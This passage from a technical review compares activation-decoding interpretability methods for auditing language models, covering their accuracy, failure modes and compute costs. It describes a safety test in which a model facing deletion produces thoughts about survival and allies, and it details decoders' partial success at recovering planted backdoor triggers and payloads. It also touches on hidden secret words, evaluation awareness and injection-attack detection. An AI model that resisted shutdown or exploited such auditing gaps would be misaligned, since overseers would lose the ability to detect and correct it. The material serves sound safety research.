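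This is much better than the results on PersonaQA, but the tasks are very different. The write vector isolates the payload, and the payloads are ordinary words that the decoder has already learned. An activation on a PersonaQA question mixes the attribute with everything else in the prompt, if it contains the attribute at all. The adapter test shows that when the signal is strong and the words are familiar, a decoder can report information it could not have learned elsewhere.

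### Why a matching sample can still mislead

A forward pass tests the sampled text as a whole. Even if the resulting activation closely matches the target, any single property of the text may be irrelevant or even wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much room there is for error. Take a target activation of length one and split it into two perpendicular parts, $v = u + w$, where $w$ encodes a single fact and makes up a share $s$ of the squared length. Suppose a sample reproduces $u$ exactly but replaces $w$ with an equally long vector $w'$ for a false fact, perpendicular to both $u$ and $w$. Then

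$$\cos(u + w,\; u + w') = \lVert u \rVert^2 = 1 - s$$

A sample can therefore score 0.88 while getting wrong a fact that accounts for 12% of the activation's squared length. The sample that replaced breast milk with gut bacteria scored 0.88. A single MAEM sample scores 0.759 on average, so a fact it gets wrong could account for 24%.

The opposite mistake is to think the activation encodes a property that only happens to appear alongside the one it does encode. In the sample about the war, a woman keeps a man's coat in the closet and puts letters in a drawer. The match might come from the war, the man's absence or the letters. An interpreter could replace "war" with another word and run the sample again. If the similarity hardly changed, the word would be incidental. If it dropped, the activation would probably encode something that "war" supplies, though this might be a broader idea such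 as loss or danger.

Even a concept that passes this test may come from the wording of the prompt and have little to do with what the model is doing. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used prompts that contained a neutral sentence and an instruction either to focus on a topic or just to mention it. MAEM named the topic for 12 of the 21 "mention" prompts but only 5 of the 21 "focus" prompts. They suggest that MAEM may pick up whatever is prominent in the prompt, which need not be what the model was told to focus on.

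## Multi-step tasks, exact values and many components

Huang and colleagues could give a nearly complete account of the addition model because both the model and its task are small. Their decoder covered 13 sites. They knew that the model was adding numbers, so the digits and carries were obvious things to look for. Two three-digit numbers can be paired in at most a million ways, so a computer can check every input.

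None of this holds for a large model working on an unfamiliar task. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens. Nobody knows in advance which intermediate results the model will use, or where it will store them.

### How many places there are to read

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in total, and Luo and colleagues read all of them at a single token. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120. Each head produces an output at every token, so over a 10,000-token transcript the number of outputs is

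$$80 \times 64 \times 10{,}000 = 51.2 \text{ million}$$

With 64 samples for each output, an interpreter would have about 3.3 billion texts to compare.

Researchers therefore have to find the important components first. Activation patching can do this by swapping in one head output at a time from a contrasting text, but testing every output in the transcript separately would take 51.2 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. If $a$ is a head's output on the original text, $a'$ is its output on the contrasting text and $M$ is the result of interest, such as a difference between two logits, then

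$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at every token, so two forward passes and one backward pass can rank them all. The estimate assumes the result changes in proportion to the activation. It can be badly wrong when a later layer responds sharply, so the highest-ranked heads still need real patching. If 25 heads at each of 20 tokens remained after patching, an interpreter would have 500 activations to read.

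Both techniques need a contrasting text and a measurable result. These are easy to find when the task is to choose between two names. If an agent abandons a plan halfway through a long transcript, it is much less clear what the contrasting text should be.

Patching one component at a time can also miss parts of the computation. GPT-2 small has backup heads that supply the right name if the main heads stop working, so removing a single head may have little effect. Luo and colleagues found high feature consistency rates for the name at these backup heads too. Inversion can therefore reveal information that patching misses, but it doesn't measure how much that information affects the answer.

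### What one layer leaves out

MAEM and NLAs avoid choosing between heads by reading the residual stream after one layer. This gives one activation per token, or 10,000 for a 10,000-token transcript. Each activation is a running total of everything the layers have added so far, and the decoder receives only that total. If the total encodes "Indonesia", it doesn't show whether a head copied the word from earlier in the text or an MLP retrieved it from a description. It also doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

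The letter-counting model shows what this leaves out. Someone who read its residual stream only after the first layer would find the exact count but miss that attention had supplied an imprecise count, which the MLP then sharpened.

A reading of one layer can still help researchers decide what to investigate. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* includes an example from a safety test in which an AI assistant called Alex learns from emails that it will be wiped at 5 pm. MAEM produced text about surviving imminent deletion at the first colon in an email's timestamp, and text about finding trustworthy allies at the second. These samples don't show how the model arrived at either idea or whether it would act on them.

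### The order of steps in a translation task

Reading several layers can show the order in which information arrives. In their translation study, Luo and colleagues used this to examine in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They wanted to explain why an activation can transfer the task to a new prompt at only a few layers, which Hendel and colleagues had left unexplained.

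The six tasks are translations from English to French, Italian or Spanish, and from each of those languages to English. There are too many possible prompts to list, so the researchers trained the decoder on 120,000 and tested it on 5,000. They read the combined output of all the heads in each layer at the last token, which reduced the sites to one per layer.

The table compares the decoder's readings with the results of moving an activation from a prompt with examples to one without. Suppose the first prompt asks for the French for "lead" and the second contains only "black". If the model then answers the second prompt with "noir", the activation carried the task, but if it answers "plomb" (lead), the activation carried the first prompt's answer.

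| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Newly clear in the attention outputs | Typical result of moving the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Neither the task nor the word | Unrelated output |
| 13–15 | The task | "noir" |
| 16 onwards | The word to translate | "plomb" |

Luo and colleagues attribute this to attention moving the task to the last token before it moves the word. For about three layers, the last token's activation represents something like "translate into French" but no word to apply it to, so the activation works in any prompt. Once the word arrives, the activation comes to represent one particular answer. They argue that later layers still contain the task information, but the word masks it.

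The timing fits this explanation in Gemma-2-2B and, one layer earlier, in LLaMA-2-7B. The claim about masking is less secure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an activation that produces "plomb" may or may not still encode the task. Inverting the residual stream at later layers would show whether the samples still share a task. A stronger test would be to block the attention outputs that deliver the word and check whether later activations could still transfer the task.

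The study also doesn't identify the heads that deliver the task information or show how the model translates "lead" into "plomb". The researchers knew which two pieces of information the task required, so they could measure each one. For an open-ended task, researchers would first have to identify the pieces.

### Naming a step that the prompt leaves out

A two-step question requires an intermediate result that never appears in the prompt. To complete "The country that is the largest island nation by area has its capital at", a model can first identify Indonesia and then recall Jakarta. Indonesia is the bridge entity, which connects the description to the answer.

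Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) released a set of such questions with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They propose that a model keeps the information it is working with in a "workspace" within the residual stream. Their tool for reading this workspace, the J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, most of them words or parts of words.

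De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 92 of these questions and 102 short passages, each with an unstated theme. Every method in the table used the activation at the last token, and all but one row used only layer 42. A method succeeded if the bridge entity or theme appeared as a whole word in any of its eight texts or, for the J-lens, among the top ten words per layer.

| Method | Bridge entity | Unstated theme |
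|---|---|---|
| NLA | 81.5% | 48.0% |
| MAEM | 50.0% | 28.4% |
| J-lens, eight layers from 36 to 50 | 41.3% | 15.7% |
| Corpus search | 31.5% | 8.8% |
| J-lens, layer 42 | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Patchscopes | 19.6% | 2.9% |

The NLA's outputs were about four times as long as MAEM's, which gave the NLA more room to mention the target. When the researchers cut these outputs to their first 64 tokens, the NLA still named the bridge entity in 67.4% of questions and the theme in 45.1% of passages. Length therefore accounts for less than half of the NLA's lead on the questions and very little of its lead on the passages.

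The J-lens results depended heavily on which layers it read. It found 25.0% of the bridge entities when reading eight layers from 28 to 42, and 58.7% when reading eight from 42 to 56. The lens could detect many bridge entities only after layer 42, the layer that MAEM and the NLA read. A researcher who relied on the lens at one early layer could wrongly conclude that the model had skipped the intermediate step.

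Some of corpus search's score is probably due to chance. Its score fell to 12.0% when a judge decided whether the texts named the bridge entity, with the correction described in the previous section. On this measure, MAEM scored 51.1% and the NLA 70.7%.

A forward pass does little to verify that a named entity is right. For the question about Indonesia, seven of MAEM's eight samples named the country, while the NLA's descriptions pointed to Australia or New Zealand. Yet the cosine similarities of their best matches overlapped, at 0.36 to 0.42 for MAEM and 0.24 to 0.45 for the NLA. Both methods' best matches came near the end of a reconstructed question about a capital, at words such as "at", and MAEM's token for "Indonesia" had a similarity near zero.

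The results reversed on a question about the ocean beside the country famous for Carnival. All eight NLA descriptions named Brazil, but seven of MAEM's samples named Jamaica. MAEM kept the form of the question but replaced the bridge entity with another country that celebrates Carnival.

Even when the decoder names the correct bridge entity, it may have recovered the question and worked out the first step itself. An untrained copy of the subject model named about 1% of the bridge entities, but a trained decoder can recover far more of the question. A better control would use questions on which the subject model gets the first step wrong. If the decoder is reading the model's intermediate result, it should name the same wrong entity.

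### What the model is told to focus on

As the previous section noted, MAEM named the topic in 57.1% of cases when prompts from Gurnee and colleagues mentioned it, but in 23.8% when the prompts told the model to focus on it. This suggests that MAEM picks up what a prompt makes salient rather than what the model is focusing on.

The choice of token may have affected the result, because MAEM read only the activation at the final full stop of a neutral sentence that the model had to copy. In a similar experiment, Gemma-3-27B was told either to think about a concept or not to think about it while writing a sentence. An NLA described every token of the sentence, and a language model graded how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average grade was 54.4 out of 100 when the model was told to think about the concept and 1.2 when it was told not to, although both prompts named the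 concept.

In that experiment, other measurements of the activations were highest at words such as "the" and "of", where the concept's name could plausibly come next. A final full stop isn't one of these positions, so MAEM might detect a model's focus better if it read the whole sentence.

### Three-digit triggers

Exact values are harder to recover than topics. The planted backdoors in the previous section show this, because each numeric adapter has to recognise one specific three-digit code.

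69% of MAEM's samples for the read vector named the trigger when it was an everyday word, such as "violin", but none did when it was a three-digit code. Corpus search named 49% of the word triggers and 5% of the codes.

The 69% is an upper bound, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues kept whichever of the read vector's two directions identified the trigger more often. Choosing the direction that better revealed the payload instead gives 43%, and averaging over both directions gives 35%. The result for codes is zero in every case.

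The adapters themselves distinguished the codes. Those with numeric triggers responded to 95.3% of test prompts containing the right code, but only 4.5% of prompts with a code one digit off. About 24% of MAEM's samples for their read vectors contained a number, often in an equation or a running total. The samples indicated that the trigger was numerical but not which number it was.

Part of the difficulty may be that the read vector only needs to separate the right code from the others, so it may not fully represent that code. The researchers also decoded only the change that each adapter made to the activation at its trigger. Their results therefore don't show whether MAEM could recover a three-digit number from the full activation of a text that contains it.

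An auditor could still learn something about a numeric backdoor from its payload, which MAEM named in 21% of samples, but running the forward pass wouldn't confirm it. Across the adapters with word triggers, 85% of the samples for the write vectors named the payload, yet the best of 16 samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.066, about the same as the 0.065 that corpus search reached for random directions.

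Several behaviours in one adapter are harder to separate. In an earlier experiment with a different decoder, the researchers trained one larger adapter on 17 behaviours, and it learned seven of them. The decoder recovered the triggers for four of those seven and the payloads for two.

### Changing the numbers in a maths problem

NLAs also struggle with exact numbers in ordinary activations. One evaluation tested the publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 900 competition problems. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. The NLAs described the activation at the last token before the answer.

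One problem asks how many cans of soup John can buy for a dollar. The evaluators changed the price of a can and recorded the activation for each version. They compared reconstructing each activation from its NLA description with using the average of all the versions as the estimate. The average was closer to the recorded activations for all three models.

To see how this can happen, write the activation for version $i$ as $h_i = \bar{h} + \delta_i$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average over versions and $\delta_i$ is the effect of the price. If $\hat{h}_i$ is the NLA's reconstruction, the average wins whenever

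$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{h}_i - h_i \rVert^2 > \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

The Gemma NLA's FVE of 0.71 means its errors equal 29% of the variance in the activations it was tested on. If changing the price produced 10% as much variance, the NLA's errors would have to be about a third of their usual size to beat predicting the average activation. An NLA can therefore describe a maths problem well and still be too imprecise to track one number in it.

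An NLA's reconstructions can do worse than the average and still reflect the number. Gemma's reconstructions reflected differences between the versions, Qwen2.5's apparently didn't, and Llama's fell somewhere in between.

The descriptions were also vague about answers. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. The descriptions mentioned the correct answer for 84% of those 45, but singled it out from other candidates for only 42%. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, the descriptions mentioned its incorrect answer 47% of the time and never singled it out.

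Some descriptions seemed to contain intermediate steps. One description, for a problem about the slope of a line through two points, included the right formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. But only 16% of the descriptions before Gemma's correct answers contained anything like a line of reasoning.

Even these steps may be guesses based on the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the reconstructor matched the activation as well from the best of ten as from the real description. The reconstruction score therefore can't show that the steps came from the subject model.

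Steering gave similarly weak evidence. In one problem, Gemma wrongly answered 561, and the description referred to Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Editing that mistake out of the description and steering with the difference produced the correct answer, 6. But steering vectors from other problems also corrected about 17% of the errors that looked suitable for the test, so the correction may have had little to do with Carmichael numbers.

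The subject models may not have worked through clear steps, especially on problems they got wrong. The test also covers only public NLAs, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's NLAs for larger Claude models are precise enough to track such numbers.

### Lists, tables and repeated text

MAEM has related trouble with features that depend on a text's structure. As an earlier section showed, it failed to activate far more features for lists, tables and templates than for topics. Eight samples failed to activate 11.6% of the 1,998 features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues grouped by the pattern that makes them fire.

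| Pattern in the feature's web examples | Features | Not fired by any of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Position in whitespace | 37 | 56.8% |
| Repetition of an earlier sequence | 44 | 40.9% |
| Formatted digits | 47 | 40.4% |
| Position of punctuation | 104 | 18.3% |
| No pattern identified | 1,588 | 8.4% |

A feature can belong to more than one group, and the table omits two groups whose failure rates could differ from the average by chance.

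Features that fire most strongly on punctuation, digits or whitespace failed 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for other features, so the token that activates a feature doesn't explain the failures. The difficulty seems to come from the surrounding pattern. A decoder can easily write a line break, but it may fail to put one after the third row of a table, where the feature requires it.

Language models can write suitable text when they see examples. In a separate set of features, MAEM missed 29.2% of those for lists and tables, while a language model that had read 16 web examples of each feature missed 3.4%. For templates, MAEM missed 33.9% and the language model missed 11.9%.

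De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction does not fully determine the context in which some features fire. If they are right, NLAs and activation oracles should have trouble with the same features.

Their attempts at retraining are consistent with this. They trained the decoder on 195 features, mostly of types it had missed, and the share it failed to activate rose from 87.7% to 90.8%. Among 49 features of types left out of that training, the share rose from 89.8% to 98.0%. If each direction contained an easily learned clue to its context, the share should have fallen for the 195 features used in training.

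Some of MAEM's failures may instead come from writing eight similar texts, even when the direction contains enough information. With one sample per feature, MAEM and the language model that saw examples each activated about 83% of features. The language model did better only with more samples, because its later attempts activated features in new ways.

The conjecture also needs to be stated more precisely. An SAE feature's direction, offset and threshold, together with the subject model, determine which texts activate the feature. A decoder might still be unable to infer the right context from the direction, but a search that repeatedly tests texts on the subject model could find that context.

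GCG does this kind of search, but the researchers didn't run it on these features. If GCG found activating texts for the features that MAEM misses, that would show that the direction is enough to guide a search and that the problem is in what the decoder learned.

Testing NLAs and activation oracles on the same features would test the prediction about other methods. Another language model could write new text from each description, and running the SAE on that text would show whether it activates the feature. The features compared would need to be similarly rare, because rare features are harder for MAEM regardless of what they respond to.

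The most direct test would be to train two versions of a decoder, one on a single activation from a passage where the feature fires and the other on the activations of several neighbouring tokens. If the second version activated many more list and table features with the same amount of training, missing context would be a likely cause of the failures.

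## What it costs to train and use a decoder

Researchers train a decoder only once, but using it takes compute for every token and site they read. With MAEM, reading each token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about nine hours on a single high-end GPU, almost all of it spent generating samples.

### Where the computing goes

The work has four parts. Researchers collect activations from the subject model, train the decoder, generate texts for the activations they want to read, and run those texts back through the subject model. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about six during training. Let the subject model have $N_s$ parameters and the decoder $N_d$. If researchers read $T$ tokens at $S$ sites and draw $k$ samples of $n$ tokens each time, the arithmetic for reading is roughly

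$$C \approx \underbrace{2N_s\,T}_{\text{collecting}} + \underbrace{2N_d\,TSkn}_{\text{generating}} + \underbrace{2N_s\,TSkn}_{\text{checking}}$$

MAEM is the same size as its subject model and generates 64 samples per activation, averaging 47 tokens each, or about 3,000 tokens in total. Generating and checking them takes about 6,000 times as much arithmetic as the subject model needed to process the original token.

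| Part | Larger subject model | More sites | More tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Costs more | Same computing, more storage | Costs more |
| Training the decoder | Costs more if the decoder is a copy of the subject model or if training scores texts with it | Costs more if each site needs its own weights | No change |
| Generating texts | Costs more only if the decoder grows too | Costs more | Costs more |
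| Checking texts | Costs more | Costs more | Costs more |

### Getting activations out of a large model

One pass over a text produces the activations at every site, so collecting them takes little compute. The software is the main difficulty. Large models run on several GPUs, each holding part of every layer, and the serving software discards activations as it goes. Some older tools work around this by rerunning the model for each layer.

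In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) instead save the activations during ordinary generation. On Llama-3.1-8B, processing 500 tokens took 20 seconds with their method and 833 seconds with their version of an older tool, on the same four GPUs. Most of the speedup probably comes from not repeating the model's computation, so a tool that already needs only one pass would gain much less. They also applied the method to Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights alone take up about 140 GB.

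Storage depends on how many activations researchers keep for each token. Desai and colleagues calculate that keeping three per layer for 1,500 tokens takes about 5.9 GB in a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. A 10,000-token transcript would need about 39 GB at that rate, but only 0.16 GB if researchers kept one activation per token from a single layer.

vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, also limits access to internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a free plug-in that captures whichever states the user lists in a configuration file. For models with public weights, then, access to activations is no longer the main obstacle.

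### Training budgets

The training budgets differ in kind as well as in size.

| Decoder | Subject model | Weights that training changes | Supervised examples | Texts in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InversionView, toy tasks | Two-layer models | The whole two-layer decoder | 100 million per task | None |
| InverseScope, name completion | GPT-2 small | Layers added to a frozen GPT-2 small | 100,000 sentences | None |
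| Open NLA | Qwen3.6-27B | Adapters in the verbaliser; the whole reconstructor, then adapters | About 124,000 | 0.9 million |
| MAEM | Qwen3.6-27B | All 27 billion | 8 million | 4.9 million |

InversionView's 100 million examples take little compute to process because its decoder is tiny and each input is a short string. The larger decoders need more compute per example because every example passes through billions of weights.

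Updating all of those weights also takes a lot of memory. MAEM's training keeps each weight and its gradient at four bytes each, and the optimiser usually stores two more four-byte numbers per weight. For 27 billion parameters, that comes to

$$27 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 432 \text{ GB}$$

De Schamphelaere and colleagues used eight GPUs, two to generate texts and six to update the decoder during reinforcement learning. The same approach would take about 6.5 terabytes of memory for a 405-billion-parameter model, while an Nvidia H200, a recent data-centre GPU, has 141 GB. Adapters avoid most of this memory use because the optimiser tracks only the small set of added weights.

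The open NLA's reinforcement learning ran for 300 steps with 3,072 descriptions per step, or about 920,000 descriptions. That is less than a fifth of MAEM's count, but the NLA's descriptions are longer. If texts in training were as long as those in the later tests (an average of 176 tokens for the NLA and 47 for MAEM), the NLA generated about 160 million tokens and MAEM about 230 million. The NLA also had to train its reconstructor, while MAEM scored its texts with the unchanged subject model.

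The table omits the compute used for the SAE that supplied half of MAEM's training directions. This SAE has about 2 million features, each with two directions of 5,120 numbers, for a total of about 21 billion weights, nearly as many as the subject model. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens, many of them repeats, then searched another billion for the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A laboratory that already has a suitable SAE can skip the training.

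Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their open Gemma-3-27B NLA took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. They warn that the full process may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models. But FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so stopping halfway would lose much less than half of the improvement.

A smaller subject model doesn't necessarily need fewer descriptions for training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains an NLA for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, with a batch size of 256 and eight descriptions per activation. If the batch size counts activations, that is about a million descriptions, slightly more than for the 27-billion-parameter NLA. The smaller model saves compute because each description requires less.

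A small NLA can also help train a larger one. The open 27-billion-parameter NLA first learned to write descriptions from the output of an 8-billion-parameter NLA. Its reconstructor reached an FVE of about 0.60 before reinforcement learning, well above the 0.3 to 0.4 typical of Anthropic's NLAs at that stage. The subject models and data differ, so the higher FVE may have other causes.

### The cost of reading one activation

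*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* gives reading times for four methods on the 27-billion-parameter subject model.

| Method | H200-seconds per activation | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM, 64 samples | 3.35 | Generating the samples in one large batch |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 6.3 | The whole search, divided among 512 activations |
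| GCG | 274.5 | The whole search, one activation at a time |
| EPO | 932.0 | The whole search, one activation at a time |

Corpus search takes less time per activation when more activations are searched together. The full search took about 54 minutes, probably spent mostly on running 595,000 overlapping windows of text through the subject model. Comparing those windows with more activations adds little time. With 10,000 activations, the search would take about 0.3 seconds per activation, a tenth of the time needed for 64 MAEM samples.

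MAEM with 64 samples therefore takes less time only for fewer than about 960 activations. A single MAEM sample usually matches better than the best window, and would take about 0.05 seconds if time is proportional to the number of samples. With one sample, MAEM would take less time for up to about 60,000 activations.

The 3.35 seconds doesn't include the time needed for checking, but the same search gives an estimate of it. The subject model processed about 185 windows per second, each 64 tokens long. At that rate, checking 64 samples of the same length would take about 0.35 seconds, or about a tenth more time. Checking takes as much arithmetic as generating but much less time, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one by one.

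GCG takes 82 times as long as generating MAEM's samples, and EPO takes 280 times as long. These ratios would shrink if the researchers included MAEM's checking time or ran several GCG or EPO searches at once. GCG and EPO also need no training, so they could use less total GPU time for a handful of activations. If training MAEM took 576 GPU-hours, as the reinforcement learning for Gemma's NLA did, MAEM would use less total GPU time than GCG after about 7,700 activations, which is fewer than one long transcript contains.

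### Reading a 10,000-token transcript

Reading every token at one layer with 64 MAEM samples takes

$$10{,}000 \times 3.35 \text{ s} = 33{,}500 \text{ s} \approx 9.3 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Checking the samples would add about an hour. Reading ten layers would take about 93 GPU-hours if one decoder worked for all of them. Reading the thousands of individual attention heads in a large model would take hundreds of times as much compute as reading ten layers.

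| Plan | GPU time for generating samples |
|---|---|
| Every token, ten layers, 64 samples | 93 hours |
| Every token, one layer, 64 samples | 9.3 hours |
| Every token, one layer, 8 samples | 1.2 hours |
| Every token, one layer, 1 sample | 9 minutes |
| 50 tokens, one layer, 64 samples | 3 minutes |
| 1 sample at every token, then 64 more at the 100 most interesting | 14 minutes |

The shorter times assume that the software fills its batches with samples for different activations.

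Drawing eight samples instead of 64 hardly affects the closest match, but it makes an uncommon kind of matching text much easier to miss. A single sample can suggest where to look, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an activation encodes because the interpreter has nothing to compare it with.

Reading fewer tokens works well when the information appears often. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model. If mentions were independent, 20 randomly chosen positions would have a 95% chance of including at least one, even at the 14% rate.

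Rare information is much easier to miss. If an idea appears at only 10 of the 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of those 10. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of evaluation awareness has this weakness.

Their NLAs generate about 500 tokens per activation, or 5 million tokens for this transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of much longer transcripts, and infeasible to do so throughout a model's reinforcement learning. Eight MAEM samples total about 380 tokens, so generating them should take slightly less compute than generating one NLA description if the decoders are the same size.

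### Smaller decoders

Generating text takes most of the compute used to read an activation, so a smaller decoder should save the most at that step. It also takes less compute to train. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares a 4-billion-parameter decoder with a 12-billion-parameter subject model that decodes its own activations.

| Training stage | 12-billion-parameter decoder | 4-billion-parameter decoder |
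|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing text | 7.1 GPU-hours per epoch | 2.7 GPU-hours per epoch |
| Answering questions | 26.5 GPU-hours per epoch | 11.6 GPU-hours per epoch |
| Best validation loss | 1.600 | 1.659 |

Over both stages, the smaller decoder takes 57% less time to train but has a slightly higher loss. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* attributes the shorter training time to storing the subject model's activations in advance, so the GPU doesn't have to hold that model during training.

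This works only when training uses a fixed set of activations. In MAEM's training, the subject model scores millions of newly written texts, so it has to stay loaded. A small decoder would reduce the compute needed to write those texts but not to score them.

Other forms of feedback also require a lot of compute. In each round of Zhao and colleagues' preference training, the decoder writes eight reconstructions of each training text, or about 1.3 million if all 165,760 texts are used. A 32-billion-parameter model then has to answer and grade two questions about each reconstruction. The best results took four or five rounds, so training the decoder takes a lot of compute, although with 4 billion parameters it needs little to run.

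Activation oracles can sometimes answer a question without generating text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then compares the scores for those two words as the next token. It asks the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. Each activation therefore needs only two short forward passes, but researchers must already know what question to ask.

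### One decoder for several layers

The estimate of 93 GPU-hours for ten layers does not include any extra training. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracle to accept activations from any layer, with the layer number given in its prompt. The evaluation-awareness study used one oracle at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth.

MAEM was trained only on activations from layer 42, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested it on layers 50 and 62. For each planted backdoor, they decoded the change that the adapter made to the activation at its trigger. When the trigger was an everyday word, 73% of samples named the payload at both layers. For numeric triggers, the rate was 21% at layer 50 and 18% at layer 62.

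These results suggest that one decoder can read some later layers without retraining. But subtracting the ordinary activation leaves mostly the adapter's contribution, which is much easier to read than a full activation. Earlier layers may also represent information too differently for this decoder to read.

### Reusing a decoder after fine-tuning

Developers often release several versions of a model, and a safety auditor may need to examine one that the decoder wasn't trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that training a new NLA for each version would cost more than the audit.

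Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained their NLAs on early fine-tuned versions of Claude models. The NLAs also seemed to transfer well to the original pretrained model and to other fine-tuned versions, although they didn't study this carefully.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides more specific evidence with a secret-word experiment. It uses four base models and three fine-tuned versions of each, which hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs had trained only on the base models, yet named the secret word in all twelve versions. Some of this success could come from text inversion, since a decoder that recovers enough hints can guess the word. The fine-tuning also used small adapters, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained much more extensively.

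Another approach is to decode the difference between the two versions' activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word this way for most of their fine-tuned models. Further reinforcement learning on activation differences improved recovery for models left out of that training. This requires running both versions on the text, but the extra forward pass takes very little compute compared with generating a description.

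### Lenses as a first pass

Reading an activation with a lens takes less compute than using a decoder, because a lens converts the activation directly into next-token probabilities without generating text. Researchers could therefore apply lenses to every activation and reserve the decoder for those that look interesting.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, developed a lens that works on the residual stream as well as on attention and MLP outputs. For an activation $h$, it computes

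$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\eta(Lh + b)\big), \qquad L = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\eta$ and $W$ are the final steps the subject model already uses to predict tokens. The scale $\alpha$ is fixed, and the lens learns only the offset $b$ and the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. It learns to match the subject model's final prediction, so training needs no labels.

For activations with $d$ dimensions, each lens has $2dr + d$ weights, compared with $d^2 + d$ for a lens with a full matrix. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where $d$ is 8,192, a lens with $r$ set to 64 has about 1.1 million weights instead of 67 million. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for that model, which together have less than a tenth as many weights as an older design with one full-matrix lens per layer.

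Reading with the lenses also takes little compute. Most of the work is scoring Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which for all 482 lenses takes about as much arithmetic as running the subject model on seven tokens. MAEM's 64 samples for a single activation contain about 3,000 tokens.

The lenses are useful for detecting some problems. One test used them to find prompts containing an injection attack, an instruction that tries to redirect the model. On five tasks that earlier work had found easy, a randomly chosen prompt with an attack looked more suspicious than a clean one 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On two harder tasks with the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 80% and 67%.

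Their toxicity experiment shows the danger of decoding only where a lens gives a strong signal. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the lenses revealed the least toxicity in MLP outputs, but changing those outputs reduced the model's toxic output the most. Across site types, visible toxicity correlated at −0.43 with the effect of intervening. A lens can also miss information that a decoder would find, as the J-lens often did on the two-step questions.

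A first pass should therefore include some randomly chosen sites as well as the strongest signals, so researchers can estimate how much the lenses miss. Even lenses are mostly untested on the largest models. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model with 96 GPUs, which shows that the software works at that size but not that the resulting lenses are useful.

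### Why outsiders can't decode closed models

Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations, so outsiders have no input for a decoder. Training an NLA or MAEM in the usual way also requires the subject model's weights, because the decoder starts as a copy of that model. A small decoder from another model family can be trained without those weights, but training and using it still require the subject model's activations.

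If a company published MAEM samples for a closed model, outsiders also couldn't check them, because they would need to run the model and see its activations to confirm that the samples match. GCG and EPO need even more access, since they use the model's gradients.

Releasing activations could expose private prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a residual stream activation almost always identifies the exact input in principle, even if recovering it is difficult. A company could instead compute how similar a submitted text's activation is to a stored one and return only that score, but outsiders would have to trust its calculation.

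Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released training code and trained NLAs for open models. People without suitable GPUs can try the NLAs on the website Neuronpedia. Outsiders can't repeat the readings of Claude Opus 4.6, because they don't have its activations or the NLA that Anthropic trained on them.
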